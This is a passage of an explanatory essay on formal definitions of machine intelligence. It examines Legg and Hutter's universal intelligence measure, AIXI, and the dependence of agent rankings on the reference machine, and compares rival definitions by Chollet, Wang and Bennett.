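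Preferring simple patterns can lead to worse results. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each one. Saying yes wins each of the first twelve notes, so an intelligent person says yes to the thirteenth too. But the questioner secretly plans to shoot anyone who does. A dim player who hasn't spotted the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that a measure of intelligence should reward the use of Occam's razor on average, even if it sometimes leads to failure.

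This is one of the easier steps to question. The number series shows what test-setters count as a right answer, but that doesn't establish how much weight every possible environment deserves. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal Turing machine (one that can imitate any other Turing machine). They call the chosen machine the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros is long but simple, because a short program can print 0 a trillion times. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. The complexity of an environment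 is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes how it behaves.

Complexity in this sense differs from difficulty. An environment with extremely complicated rules would still be very easy if it gave the full reward whatever the agent did.

An environment with complexity K has a weight of 2^(−K), so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. The weight equals the probability that K coin tosses produce one particular K-bit program.

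### The formula, with an example

Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent as

**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ, π)**

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment. Σ is an instruction to add up the results for every μ in the class E, which contains all computable environments whose rewards never total more than 1.
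- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, so 2^(−K(μ)) is its weight.
- V(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.

The weights add up to no more than 1, because Legg and Hutter use a kind of reference machine on which no program is the beginning of another. An agent's score is therefore always between 0 and 1.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits, and two agents, A and B:

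| Complexity | Weight | A's reward | B's reward | Added to A's score | Added to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.025 | 0.100 |
| 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.006 | 0.028 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.256** | **0.253** |

A ranks just above B, although B does far better in two of the three environments. With equal weights, B would average 0.73 and A only 0.43.

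*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) criticises this bias towards simple environments. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but the paper argues that the rest almost completely determine an agent's score. Each environment above 100 bits can add at most 2^(−100) to the score, though infinitely many of them share the remaining weight.

### Which agents score highest

Nobody can calculate these sums for real agents, so Legg and Hutter rank some sample agents by reasoning about them instead. An agent that acts at random scores low because it can't exploit even the simplest pattern. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low. It plays chess extremely well, but chess takes many bits to describe and so has little weight, and Deep Blue can't do anything else.

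A very simple learner ranks above both. It keeps a table of the average reward that has followed each action after each observation. It picks the action with the highest average nine times in ten, and otherwise acts at random.

Two small environments show where better learners outperform this one. In the first, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous action. The simple learner can't learn to alternate because its table doesn't include its last action, but a learner that tracks the last two rounds can. In the second environment, the agent can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Over the first two rounds, resting twice earns about 0.05, while climbing and sliding earns 0.25. An agent that looks only one round ahead prefers to rest, while one that adds up the next two rewards prefers to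 climb. Legg and Hutter conclude that the agent that plans ahead ranks first, the one with the longer memory second, and the simple learner third.

This order matches most people's intuitions, but it hasn't been strictly proved. A learner with a longer memory has a bigger table to fill, so it may do worse in environments that the simple learner can already handle. Learning slowly can also mean missing much of the reward. In both of the small environments the rewards halve each round, so after ten rounds less than a thousandth of the total is left.

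At the top of the ranking is AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. It works like this:

1. At the start, AIXI treats every environment in the class as possible and uses the weights in the formula as their probabilities. In the three-environment example, it would consider the 2-bit environment twice as likely as the 3-bit one and eight times as likely as the 5-bit one.
2. After each observation and reward, it raises the probability of environments that made this result likely and lowers the probability of the others.
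3. Before each action, it considers every possible future and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

An agent's score is the reward it could expect if someone picked its environment at random using the formula's weights. AIXI ranks first because it chooses its actions to maximise that expected reward. Legg and Hutter derived their measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations, so AIXI's position isn't independent evidence that the formula captures intelligence. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that AIXI ranks first only if it and the measure use the same reference machine.

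AIXI has the highest total score, but it need not score highest in every environment. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, note that a more specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, but that AIXI overtakes such algorithms as the set becomes broader. Legg and Hutter had earlier cited a proof that AIXI eventually performs optimally wherever a general agent can. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that a bad choice of starting probabilities can prevent AIXI from coming to act optimally in every computable environment, as researchers had hoped to show it would.

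People's place in the ranking is unclear. Legg and Hutter expect a person to do well in very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the senses, so they think people might not score that high compared with some learning algorithms. That possibility counts against the formula on Carnap's similarity criterion, because people are the standard example of intelligent beings.

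Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds the class of all computable tasks too broad could restrict it to tasks of "current and future human interest". Humans would presumably do better on that version. But strictly restricting the class would invalidate many of the optimality results about AIXI, and someone would have to decide what interests humans. It would also base the definition on one species, which Legg and Hutter had wanted to avoid.

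### What nobody can compute

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. To be sure of finding the shortest program that prints a given string, we would have to run all the shorter ones to check that none of them prints it. Some of them run forever, and no Turing machine can identify all of those. We can search for shorter programs that work, and the length of each one we find is an upper limit on the complexity, but in general we can't tell when we have found the shortest.

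The formula uses the complexity of every environment, which is uncomputable, so universal intelligence is uncomputable too, as is AIXI. In a variant with punishments as well as rewards, no program can determine in every case whether an agent's score is positive or negative. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) shows that such a program could be used to tell which programs eventually stop, which no program can do in every case.

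Legg and Hutter accept this because, as in their comparison with randomness, they don't expect a definition to also serve as a practical test. Turing's definition of computability doesn't either, but mathematicians can use it to prove things about particular functions, and this is much harder with universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter admit that it is usually difficult to establish which of two more complex agents has the higher score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* expresses doubt that anyone will prove interesting structural properties of the measure. Even Genewein and colleagues, who use the score to explain what they mean by superintelligence, describe their use of it as "not literal".

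### Objections to the formula

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table. It could convince people that it was intelligent, although it would seem to have no intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that an agent with a high score can, by definition, succeed in a wide range of environments, and that they "simply do not care" how it does so.

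The objection is stronger than this reply suggests. A finite table can list what AIXI would do after every possible sequence of observations and rewards in the first N rounds, because there are finitely many such sequences. An agent that follows the table misses only the reward that AIXI would earn after round N. Total rewards and total weights are both limited, so with a large enough N, the table's score comes as close as we like to the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter can consistently accept this, because they define intelligence by what an agent achieves. But people who think that intelligence depends on how an agent reaches its answers will see the table as a counterexample, and the reply gives them no reason to change their minds.

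They respond similarly to the philosopher John Searle, who imagined sitting in a room and following written rules to answer questions in Chinese without understanding the language. If understanding makes a measurable difference to performance, they reply, the formula already accounts for it; otherwise, it doesn't matter for their purposes. They treat consciousness, emotion and free will the same way. This reply works better than the one to Block, because Searle could be right that the room understands nothing even if it is extremely capable. It still leaves some disagreement about the word "intelligence", because the statement signed by 52 experts includes comprehending complex ideas, and some people will deny that the room comprehends anything.

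A more technical objection uses the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, it shows that all methods do equally well when we average over every possible problem with equal weights. For example, suppose an agent sees the first two bits of a three-bit sequence and has to guess the third. Of the eight possible sequences, two start with any given pair of bits, and one of them ends in 0 and the other in 1. Every way of guessing is therefore right in exactly four of the eight cases. Bruce Edmonds argued that because of this theorem, no agent can be universally intelligent.

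Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes equal weights, which their formula doesn't use. This fully answers the objection, but it also shows how much the scores depend on the weights. In the three-bit example, one way of guessing can be better than another only if some sequences count for more. Critics who reject the reasons for giving simple environments more weight also have reason to reject the resulting differences in score.

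Another worry is that the universe might not be computable. Legg and Hutter answer that standard physics contains no uncomputable laws, and that quantum computers are faster at some tasks but can't compute anything that ordinary computers can't. If physicists did find an uncomputable process, the definition could be extended to cover it. Even without that, an agent that copes with computable environments would probably still do well, because computable approximations have been extremely accurate so far. That accuracy seems enough to justify assuming computability in practice.

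The assumption is less secure as part of a permanent definition. Genewein and colleagues call it a widely accepted conjecture that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources. Turing's argument about the clerk doesn't support this conjecture. Legg and Hutter suggest that a well-defined measure broader than theirs would seem to contradict the Church–Turing thesis, since it would let us effectively measure performance on uncomputable problems. But their own measure isn't effectively computable, so it is unclear why a broader one would have to be.

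Legg and Hutter are least convincing about the limit on total reward. The universe doesn't limit how much good can happen to anyone, so it isn't clear why an environment should. They say that a more accurate model would have a separate goal system, which interprets what happens and gives rewards. The limit would then apply to the goal system, which they make part of the environment only for convenience. This explains where the limit belongs but not why there should be one. They add that discounting later rewards is an easy way to impose it, but they had already rejected discounting at a fixed rate because someone has to choose the rate.

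Some such restriction may be unavoidable. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces AIXI's rewards with a more general function that assigns a value to each possible history. The function has to be continuous to guarantee that a best way of acting exists. Continuity means roughly that events in the very distant future can make only a tiny difference to the value.

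### Turning the formula into a test

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes a way to estimate scores without calculating any complexities. The method generates programs at random and uses each one as an environment. Every extra bit makes a program half as likely to come up, so simpler environments appear more often. An agent's score is its average reward over the sample. This differs slightly from the original formula because every program that produces an environment adds to that environment's weight, not just the shortest one.

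Legg and Veness based the reference machine on BF, a programming language with only eight instructions, and added a ninth that writes a random symbol. In each round, the program reads the agent's recent actions and outputs a reward from −100 to +100, followed by an observation. They discard any program that takes more than 1,000 steps to do this, since they can't tell whether it would ever stop. About 90% of programs finish in time. They also run each program twice, once with positive and negative rewards swapped, so that an agent acting at random scores zero on average.

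They tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. In runs of 100,000 rounds, the agents finished in this order, from lowest to highest:

1. **Random** picks its actions at random.
2. **Freq** usually picks the action with the best average reward and ignores its observations.
3. **Q(0)** learns how much reward each action leads to in the long run, given the current observation.
4. **Q(λ)** does the same but also gives earlier actions some credit for a reward.
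5. **HLQ(λ)** is like Q(λ) but adjusts its own learning rate.
6. **MC-AIXI** is a computable approximation of AIXI that builds a model of its environment and plans by sampling possible futures.

The random agent scored zero by design. Legg and Veness plot the other five agents between about 35 and 60 in runs of various lengths. MC-AIXI learned slowly and lost its lead in shorter runs, while the other agents stayed in the same order. MC-AIXI consistently scored higher when it had more simulated futures to plan with.

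The sample also gives some idea of how much simple environments dominate. Nearly 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had twenty or more. Legg and Veness found that programs with fewer than five symbols produced uninteresting environments, and that many programs with thirty seemed incomprehensible to them.

Ondřej Vadinský repeated the experiment with new samples in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (2016). With the default settings, he got the same order of agents, and the four simpler learners scored within 1.4 points of the original results. MC-AIXI scored 3.5 points higher than in the original for runs of 1,000 rounds and 4.3 points lower for runs of 100,000. But when he changed the number of possible actions, the order changed too, whereas Legg and Veness had found no real difference. Vadinský suspects that the agents' settings were too finely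 tuned to the default version.

He also tried 840 different settings for MC-AIXI in runs of 100,000 rounds. Average scores for groups of these settings ranged from about 27 to 52, about as wide a range as that across all five learning agents in Legg and Veness's chart. Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, considers the test reliable overall but notes that the differences between agents are small and that the environments may not be complex enough.

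A later experiment gives the same impression. Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, tested two kinds of agent that learn with neural networks. The test showed large differences after short training, but with enough training, the agents' best scores were comparable to those of Q-learning, the much older method behind Q(0) and Q(λ). If the test can barely separate trained neural networks from Q-learning's lookup table of estimated rewards, a high score may be weak evidence of how an agent would cope with harder problems.

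Legg and Veness acknowledge that no experiment can confirm that a test of intelligence is correct. They think the measure's dependence on the reference machine is perhaps its most worrying problem, and they had tried only one reference machine, BF.

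## Why does that formula depend on an arbitrary choice of machine?

Universal intelligence weights each environment by the length of its shortest program, and that length depends on the programming language. Sorting a list takes one instruction in a language with a built-in sorting command and dozens in one without. Someone therefore has to choose a reference machine from infinitely many universal Turing machines. Legg and Veness concede that none of them is canonical and that the choice can significantly affect test results.

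### The invariance theorem

For many purposes the choice makes little difference. *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) gives a version of the invariance theorem in which any string's complexities on any two universal machines differ by at most C bits, where C is a constant that depends on the two machines but not on the string.

The proof relies on V being universal, which means it can imitate U once it has read a fixed program, called an interpreter. Suppose the interpreter is 700 bits long. Putting it in front of any program for U makes a program that produces the same output on V, so a string's complexity on V is at most 700 bits greater than on U. An interpreter for V that runs on U gives a limit in the other direction, and C can be the length of the longer interpreter. For a string with a complexity of a billion bits, a difference of 700 bits hardly matters.

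For a single string, though, the choice can matter enormously. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example. If you toss a coin a million times and write down the results as a string of bits, the shortest program for that string on an ordinary machine is almost certainly about a million bits long. But you could build a second machine that prints the string when its program is just 0, and that treats 1 followed by anything else as a program for the ordinary machine. The string's complexity on the second machine is one bit, yet that machine is still universal, because it can run any of the ordinary machine's programs with a 1 added to the front.

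This doesn't contradict the theorem, since C for these two machines is about a million. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains that the order of the choices matters. If we first fix two machines and then look at longer and longer strings, the difference in complexity per digit shrinks towards zero. If we start with a string and then pick the machines, the difference can be any size.

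Universal intelligence is closer to the second case. The simplest environments receive most of the weight, and their programs may be only a few dozen bits long, so a constant of 700 bits could completely change which environments are simplest.

### Why prediction survives a bad machine

AIXI makes its forecasts using Solomonoff induction, a method Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. A simplified version gives every program of length L a weight of 2^(−L) and drops the programs whose output contradicts the bits seen so far. It then predicts whichever next bit has more total weight among the remaining programs.

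Each wrong guess removes at least half of the remaining weight, because the wrong programs had at least as much weight as the right ones. The total starts at no more than 1, so after n wrong guesses at most 2^(−n) is left. If a program of length K prints the sequence, its weight of 2^(−K) always remains, so there can be at most K wrong guesses.

The predictor therefore makes at most 40 wrong guesses on a sequence with a complexity of 40 bits, however long the sequence continues. On a machine that needs a 700-bit interpreter, the limit rises to 740. Those extra mistakes might do harm, but the predictor makes only finitely many and then gets every bit right. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) conclude that compression and prediction work for any choice of universal machine. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in this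 field have treated the choice as largely insignificant, and they prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine.

### Why the ranking of agents does not survive

The ranking of two agents usually doesn't hold for every universal machine. In the three-environment example, the complexities were 2, 3 and 5 bits, and agent A narrowly beat agent B by 0.256 to 0.253. Suppose that on another machine the first environment takes 3 bits and the second takes 2:

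| Old complexity | New complexity | New weight | A's reward | B's reward | Added to A's score | Added to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.113 | 0.063 |
| 3 bits | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.050 | 0.200 |
| 5 bits | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.006 | 0.028 |
| **Total** | | | | | **0.169** | **0.291** |

B now wins easily, even though the agents behave exactly as before and earn the same rewards, and no complexity has changed by more than one bit.

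The invariance theorem limits how much a score can change when the machine changes. If complexities change by at most C bits, each weight changes by a factor of at most 2^C, and so does the total score. With C = 1, a score can at most double or halve, which is enough to reverse a close ranking. With C = 700, the maximum factor has 211 digits, and since all scores lie between 0 and 1, the limit rules out almost nothing.

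Universal intelligence differs from computability here, since changing the formalism never changes whether a function is computable. All universal machines also agree on which environments are computable, so the class of environments in Legg and Hutter's formula is as settled as Turing's definition. But the equivalence results cover only what programs can compute, while the formula's weights depend on program length, which varies from machine to machine. Changing the reference machine can therefore reverse which of two agents is more intelligent.

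### How badly AIXI can do

Hutter himself is one of the two people who did most to expose this problem. Leike and Hutter describe their results as "entirely negative".

Leike and Hutter's basic tool is a way to rig the weights in favour of any one computable environment. They shrink all of an ordinary machine's weights to a thousandth of their size and give the remaining 0.999 to that environment. Every environment still has some weight, and they show that the new weights are just as legitimate as the old ones. We can picture a machine that has a very short program for the favoured environment and needs programs about ten bits longer for everything else, since 2^(−10) is roughly a thousandth.

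Suppose the favoured environment offers two actions in the first round. One leads to "heaven", where the reward is 1 forever, and the other to "hell", where it is 0 forever. (Leike and Hutter scale rewards so that 1 forever gives a total of 1.) An agent scores above 0.999 if it picks heaven and below 0.001 if it picks hell, whatever it does in other environments. If AIXI, built on an ordinary machine, happens to start with the action that leads to hell, it scores near the bottom, while a program that repeats the other action forever scores near the top.

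AIXI can't recover from hell, so this example is weak evidence about its ability to learn. The "dogmatic prior" shows that AIXI can also fail to learn when it has every opportunity. A prior is a set of starting probabilities, which for AIXI are the weights. A dogmatic prior can be built around any computable policy, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation. It gives a weight of 1/2 to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy and gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. It also multiplies the ordinary weights by a small number, ε/2.

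If ε is 0.01, the hell environment starts with about 99% of the total weight. While AIXI obeys the policy, it sees the same things it would see in a normal world, so its observations don't make hell any less likely. If it disobeys, it can get a reward only in the 1% of cases where there is no hell, so its expected reward is less than 0.01. AIXI therefore obeys as long as its expected reward from obeying is more than 0.01.

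The policy can be bad. Leike and Hutter imagine a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and a policy that gets every third bit right. An AIXI that is dogmatic about this policy earns 1/3 on average, while an agent that guesses at random earns 1/2. But an AIXI that cares only about the next reward still succeeds at this task, because the threat of future hell doesn't deter it.

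A predictor can recover from a bad choice of machine because it sees the next bit whatever it guessed and can correct its weights. An agent may not recover, because it sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI does learn to predict how well its own behaviour will turn out, but it may never learn about better options it doesn't try.

Their "indifference prior" makes every policy equally good for an agent that cares only about a fixed number of rounds. Suppose there is one round and two buttons, and only the left button gives a reward of 1. The rigged machine has a program for this environment and an equally long one for the same environment with the buttons swapped. The agent can't tell which environment it is in, so both buttons have an expected reward of 1/2. For m rounds, the machine needs an equally long program for each of the 2^m patterns of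 swaps. Every policy then has the same expected reward, so all policies tie for the highest score.

Leike and Hutter draw three conclusions about the intelligence measure:

- For any version of the measure, some version of AIXI scores as close as we like to the lowest possible score. Someone only has to make AIXI dogmatic about a terrible policy.
- For any version of AIXI, some version of the measure gives it a score close to 0 while other agents score close to 1.
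- For any computable policy, some version of the measure gives it a score as close as we like to the highest. This includes the policy of doing nothing. If the prior is dogmatic about doing nothing, AIXI itself does nothing for as many rounds as matter, and AIXI has the highest score when it shares its prior with the measure.

Pareto optimality is a standard that needs no weights, but it doesn't distinguish AIXI from other agents. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, and Leike and Hutter later proved that every other agent is too. For any two agents that behave differently, we can construct an environment that leads both to the point where they first choose different actions, then gives a reward of 1 forever for the first agent's choice and 0 forever for the second's.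 Since we can favor either agent this way, neither does at least as well as the other in every environment.

This result implies, without relying on hell or dogma, that changing the universal machine can reverse the order of any two agents with different scores. For any such pair, there must be one environment where the first agent does better and another where the second does. A machine that gives nearly all the weight to the first environment ranks the first agent higher, and a machine that gives it to the second environment ranks the second agent higher.

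One standard holds for any machine, but it concerns only the long run. In 2013, Tor Lattimore designed an agent that explores more than AIXI does. Averaged over time, its prospects approach the best possible in every environment in the class. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard, because an agent can meet it by walking into a trap, where rewards are low but it can no longer do better. Lattimore's agent also has to take exploratory actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

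### The search for a natural machine

An obvious defence is that these machines are contrived. Nobody would choose a machine with a built-in hell for agents that disobey an arbitrary rule. If there were a natural reference machine, the formula could use that one.

Müller tried to find out mathematically which machines are natural. In his coin-toss example, the contrived machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single bit, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the contrived one. He suspected that unnatural machines are hard to imitate in general, so he studied a random walk from machine to machine. The walk starts at any universal machine, which reads a random bit and then behaves like some other machine, whose programs are whatever comes after that bit. If the new machine is also universal, the walk continues from there. It should rarely arrive at contrived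 machines, because reaching one takes a long run of exactly the right bits. If the walk visited each machine with a stable long-run frequency, those frequencies could serve as weights, and averaging over all machines would give a complexity that didn't depend on any one of them.

No such frequencies exist. Müller constructed an endless chain of universal machines in which the walk passes from the first to the second with probability at least 1/2, from the second to the third with probability at least 3/4, then 7/8, and so on. These probabilities multiply to about 0.289, so a walk that starts on the chain has at least about a 28.9% chance of following it forever. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine is a slightly modified copy of the one before.

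Stable frequencies do exist for some smaller sets of machines, but then someone has to choose the set. Müller proved that no set is uniquely natural. If a set works, we can relabel the outputs of all its machines by a computable rule to get a set that works equally well, and for many such rules the new set differs from the old one. He compares this to describing a box of gas by listing its particles' positions first or their velocities first. Both descriptions are equally good, but their complexities can differ. Müller concludes that, for this reason, every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must fail.

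His argument is convincing against any method that relies only on how machines imitate one another, because relabelling doesn't change how they do so. People could still agree on a reference machine by convention, as they agree on units of length. But that convention would determine which of two agents is more intelligent, whereas switching from metres to feet never changes which of two tables is longer.

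In 2005 Hutter made another proposal, which was to accept only machines that a given reference machine can imitate with a short interpreter. One could also require a short interpreter in the other direction. This would exclude the indifference prior for a long-lived agent, because its machine needs one extra bit for every round. It is much less effective against the dogmatic prior. With ε at 0.001, the dogmatic machine can imitate the ordinary one using ten extra bits. In the other direction, the interpreter needs a fixed number of bits plus enough to describe ε and the policy, and "do nothing" is a very short policy. Leike and Hutter admit that the proposal only shifts the problem to choosing the reference machine.

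Dropping the weights also leaves an arbitrary choice. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* treats environments as voters, each of which votes for the agent that earns more reward in it. A rule then decides which groups of environments count as a winning majority. With finitely many voters, a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow implies that any rule meeting some reasonable conditions makes one voter a dictator. With infinitely many, there are rules without a dictator, but each corresponds to what is called a free ultrafilter. Mathematicians can prove that free ultrafilters exist but can't write one down. Different ultrafilters give different ways of comparing agents, so the comparison depends on the choice of ultrafilter instead of the choice of machine.

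### What ordinary machines do

The results about rigged machines show what can happen, but not how much ordinary machines disagree. Legg and Veness expected the choice of machine to matter, but perhaps not enough to prevent a useful test. A machine resembling the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists. One resembling Prolog, a logic-based language, would favour environments with logical rules. They also considered a machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, which would match the real world better but be far harder to develop.

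They settled on BF, which gave the order they expected. They then tried tapes with 2, 10 and 20 symbols instead of 5, gave observations more room, swapped the order of observation and reward, and let programs run longer. The results were qualitatively the same each time, though agents took longer to learn with more symbols.

This is some evidence that a simple machine nobody has rigged can give sensible results. It is weak evidence that different simple machines give similar results, because all the variants were versions of BF, and Legg and Veness call their result "one data point". Vadinský's results show that even versions of BF can give different results. A better test would run the same agents on machines based on Lisp and Prolog and compare the rankings.

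Legg and Veness also suggest that AIXI would score highly on any machine if it could first practise on sample environments. Leike and Hutter's later work makes this doubtful, because an AIXI that always follows its policy during practice learns nothing about what would happen if it acted differently.

### Recent work on choosing the weights

Two papers from 2026 address the choice of weights for prediction. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, averages over all universal machines, each with its own weight. As data come in, the machines that predicted them well count for more in the average. The excess error per sequence, relative to the source that produced the data, shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows.

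But Young also proves that every weighted average of the machines' priors is identical to the prior of some single universal machine, and that every universal machine's prior is such an average. Choosing weights for the machines is therefore the same problem as choosing a machine. It also means that anyone who defends the formula by arguing that a natural machine might exist can't call a prior natural just because it averages over all machines with arbitrary weights.

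Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give up the search for an absolute notion of simplicity. They observe that any set of probabilities can be described as a preference for simplicity, because some code always gives the most probable things the shortest descriptions. This weakens Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor, since "prefer the simplest" has no definite meaning until someone picks a language.

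Ebtekar and colleagues replace simplicity with accessibility, which depends on the information someone already has. For a person who has memorised *Hamlet*, the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough to identify the whole play, while someone who has never come across it needs the full text. They give a universal machine access to a store of all the observer's information and measure program lengths on that machine. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better only if its code contains information about the data that the store lacks. They also argue that choosing the wrong machine is not a concern, because any better machine the observer has access to is already in the store.

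This is a good answer for anyone making predictions, who has to start from what they know anyway. But if it were used to define intelligence, an agent's score would depend on whose information is in the store. Two observers who know different things could rank the same agents differently, and neither would be wrong.

Sterkenburg is more sceptical about the whole search. Solomonoff's theory justifies all universal machines equally, so an argument for a particular one has to come from outside the theory. He suspects that such arguments are really arguments for particular assumptions about the world.

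### No computable predictor can learn every pattern

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, another obstacle would remain, which Legg (2006) describes in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* For any computable predictor, there is a computable sequence that it gets wrong every time. Each bit of that sequence is the opposite of what the predictor guesses after seeing the earlier bits. If a predictor guesses 0 at first and then always expects the last bit to repeat, for example, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which almost anyone would soon work out.

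Adding randomness to the predictor doesn't help much. A program can estimate which bit the predictor assigns a lower probability and output that bit, so the predictor does no better than chance.

The sequence is barely more complex than the predictor, because a program that generates it needs only a copy of the predictor and a few instructions for reversing the guesses. So a predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits only if its own complexity is at least about n bits. Legg shows that predictors of roughly this size exist. But no short program can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity, even with unlimited time and data.

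The formula's environments include prediction tasks, so the same argument applies to agents. Whichever reference machine is chosen, for every computable agent that always acts, there is a computable environment that rewards correct guesses but in which the agent never earns a reward.

Computability has no such problem, because a universal Turing machine is itself a Turing machine. Diagonalisation doesn't rule this out, because some programs never finish. That exception isn't available to a predictor, which must output a prediction every time.

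In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind against Carnap's attempt to formalise inductive reasoning. Putnam wanted a universal method to be computable and to detect every computable pattern eventually, and he proved that no method can do both. Sterkenburg describes Solomonoff's theory as an attempt to escape this kind of argument as Turing machines do, by including programs that may stop producing output. This works for the weights, because the enlarged class contains universal members, but it fails for the predictions derived from them. A program can approach the weights steadily from below, but Sterkenburg uses another diagonal argument to prove that it can't approach the predictions this way.

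Real programs can therefore at best approximate the ideal predictor, and what counts as an approximation depends on the choice of machine. Sterkenburg points out that for any computable prediction method, we can pick a universal machine and limits on its running time so that the method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal.

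## Do rival formal definitions pick out the same thing?

Church and Turing defined computability in very different ways, and their definitions turned out to pick out the same functions. Several researchers have proposed alternatives to universal intelligence, and if these agreed too, that would suggest they had all found the same property. Four cases help to show whether they do:

- **The lookup table** is like Block's, with a stored response to every possible history of inputs up to some enormous length.
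- **AIXI** is Hutter's ideal agent, which needs unlimited computing power.
- **The fast novice** has few skills but picks up new ones from a handful of examples.
- **The frozen expert** does many tasks very well, but nothing that happens to it now can change how it responds.

### Definitions that reward learning

The software engineer François Chollet thinks skill is a poor guide to intelligence because developers can buy it. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, they can make a system good at almost any task without making it better at learning new ones. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. For a single task, the core of his formula is

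**efficiency = GD ÷ (P + E)**

All three quantities are fractions of the information in the task's solution, which is the shortest program that does the task well enough:

- P stands for priors, the share of this information that the system has before it starts learning.
- E stands for experience, the share that it gets from training. Information that it fails to absorb counts again the next time it comes up.
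- GD stands for generalisation difficulty, the share that the system has to work out for itself. Neither its priors nor the shortest program that handles the training examples supplies this part.

Suppose a solution contains 100 bits of information. Two learners each start with 20 of those bits, and the training examples leave them 50 bits to work out. One learner needs 30 bits of experience, so its efficiency is 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The other has to see the same examples repeatedly and needs 80 bits, so its efficiency is 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5. A system that starts with all 100 bits has nothing left to work out, so its efficiency is 0 even though it does the task perfectly.

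The full formula combines these results:

**I = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD ÷ (P + E)]**

Here ω is the weight of the task, θ is the level of skill required, and p(C) is the probability of a course of training C. The sum covers every course that gets the system to the required level. Someone has to choose the tasks and their weights. Chollet rejects scoring systems on every possible environment and prefers tasks within the range of human experience.

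In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

The computer scientist Pei Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, also ties intelligence to learning but gives no formula. He defines it as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Knowledge is insufficient if the system has no perfect procedure for a problem, and resources are insufficient if it couldn't afford to run one. Wang spells this out in three conditions:

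- The system is finite, so it has to manage its limited speed and memory.
- It works in real time. New tasks can arrive at any moment, and answers lose value as time passes.
- It is open to tasks with any content, including ones that conflict with its beliefs or go beyond its skills.

Wang defines adaptation as using past experience to predict the future and ration resources. An attempt to do this counts as adaptive even if it fails. For example, learning a sensible lesson from the past is still adaptive if the world changes so much that the lesson makes things worse.

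Wang defines intelligence partly by contrast with computation, the notion that Turing made exact. He says the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", which he identifies with instinct in animals and computation in computers. An ordinary computation treats the same problem in the same way every time, whereas Wang's program, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), may treat a repeated question differently because its memory has changed in the meantime. The contrast is limited, because NARS is still a program, and a Turing machine could work out each of its responses from a full record of its inputs and their timing.

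In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023), Michael Timothy Bennett proposes that when several rules give the right decisions in the cases a learner has already seen, the learner should choose the weakest, meaning the one that rules out the least. Legg and Hutter would prefer the simplest. Bennett measures a rule's weakness by counting everything it allows.

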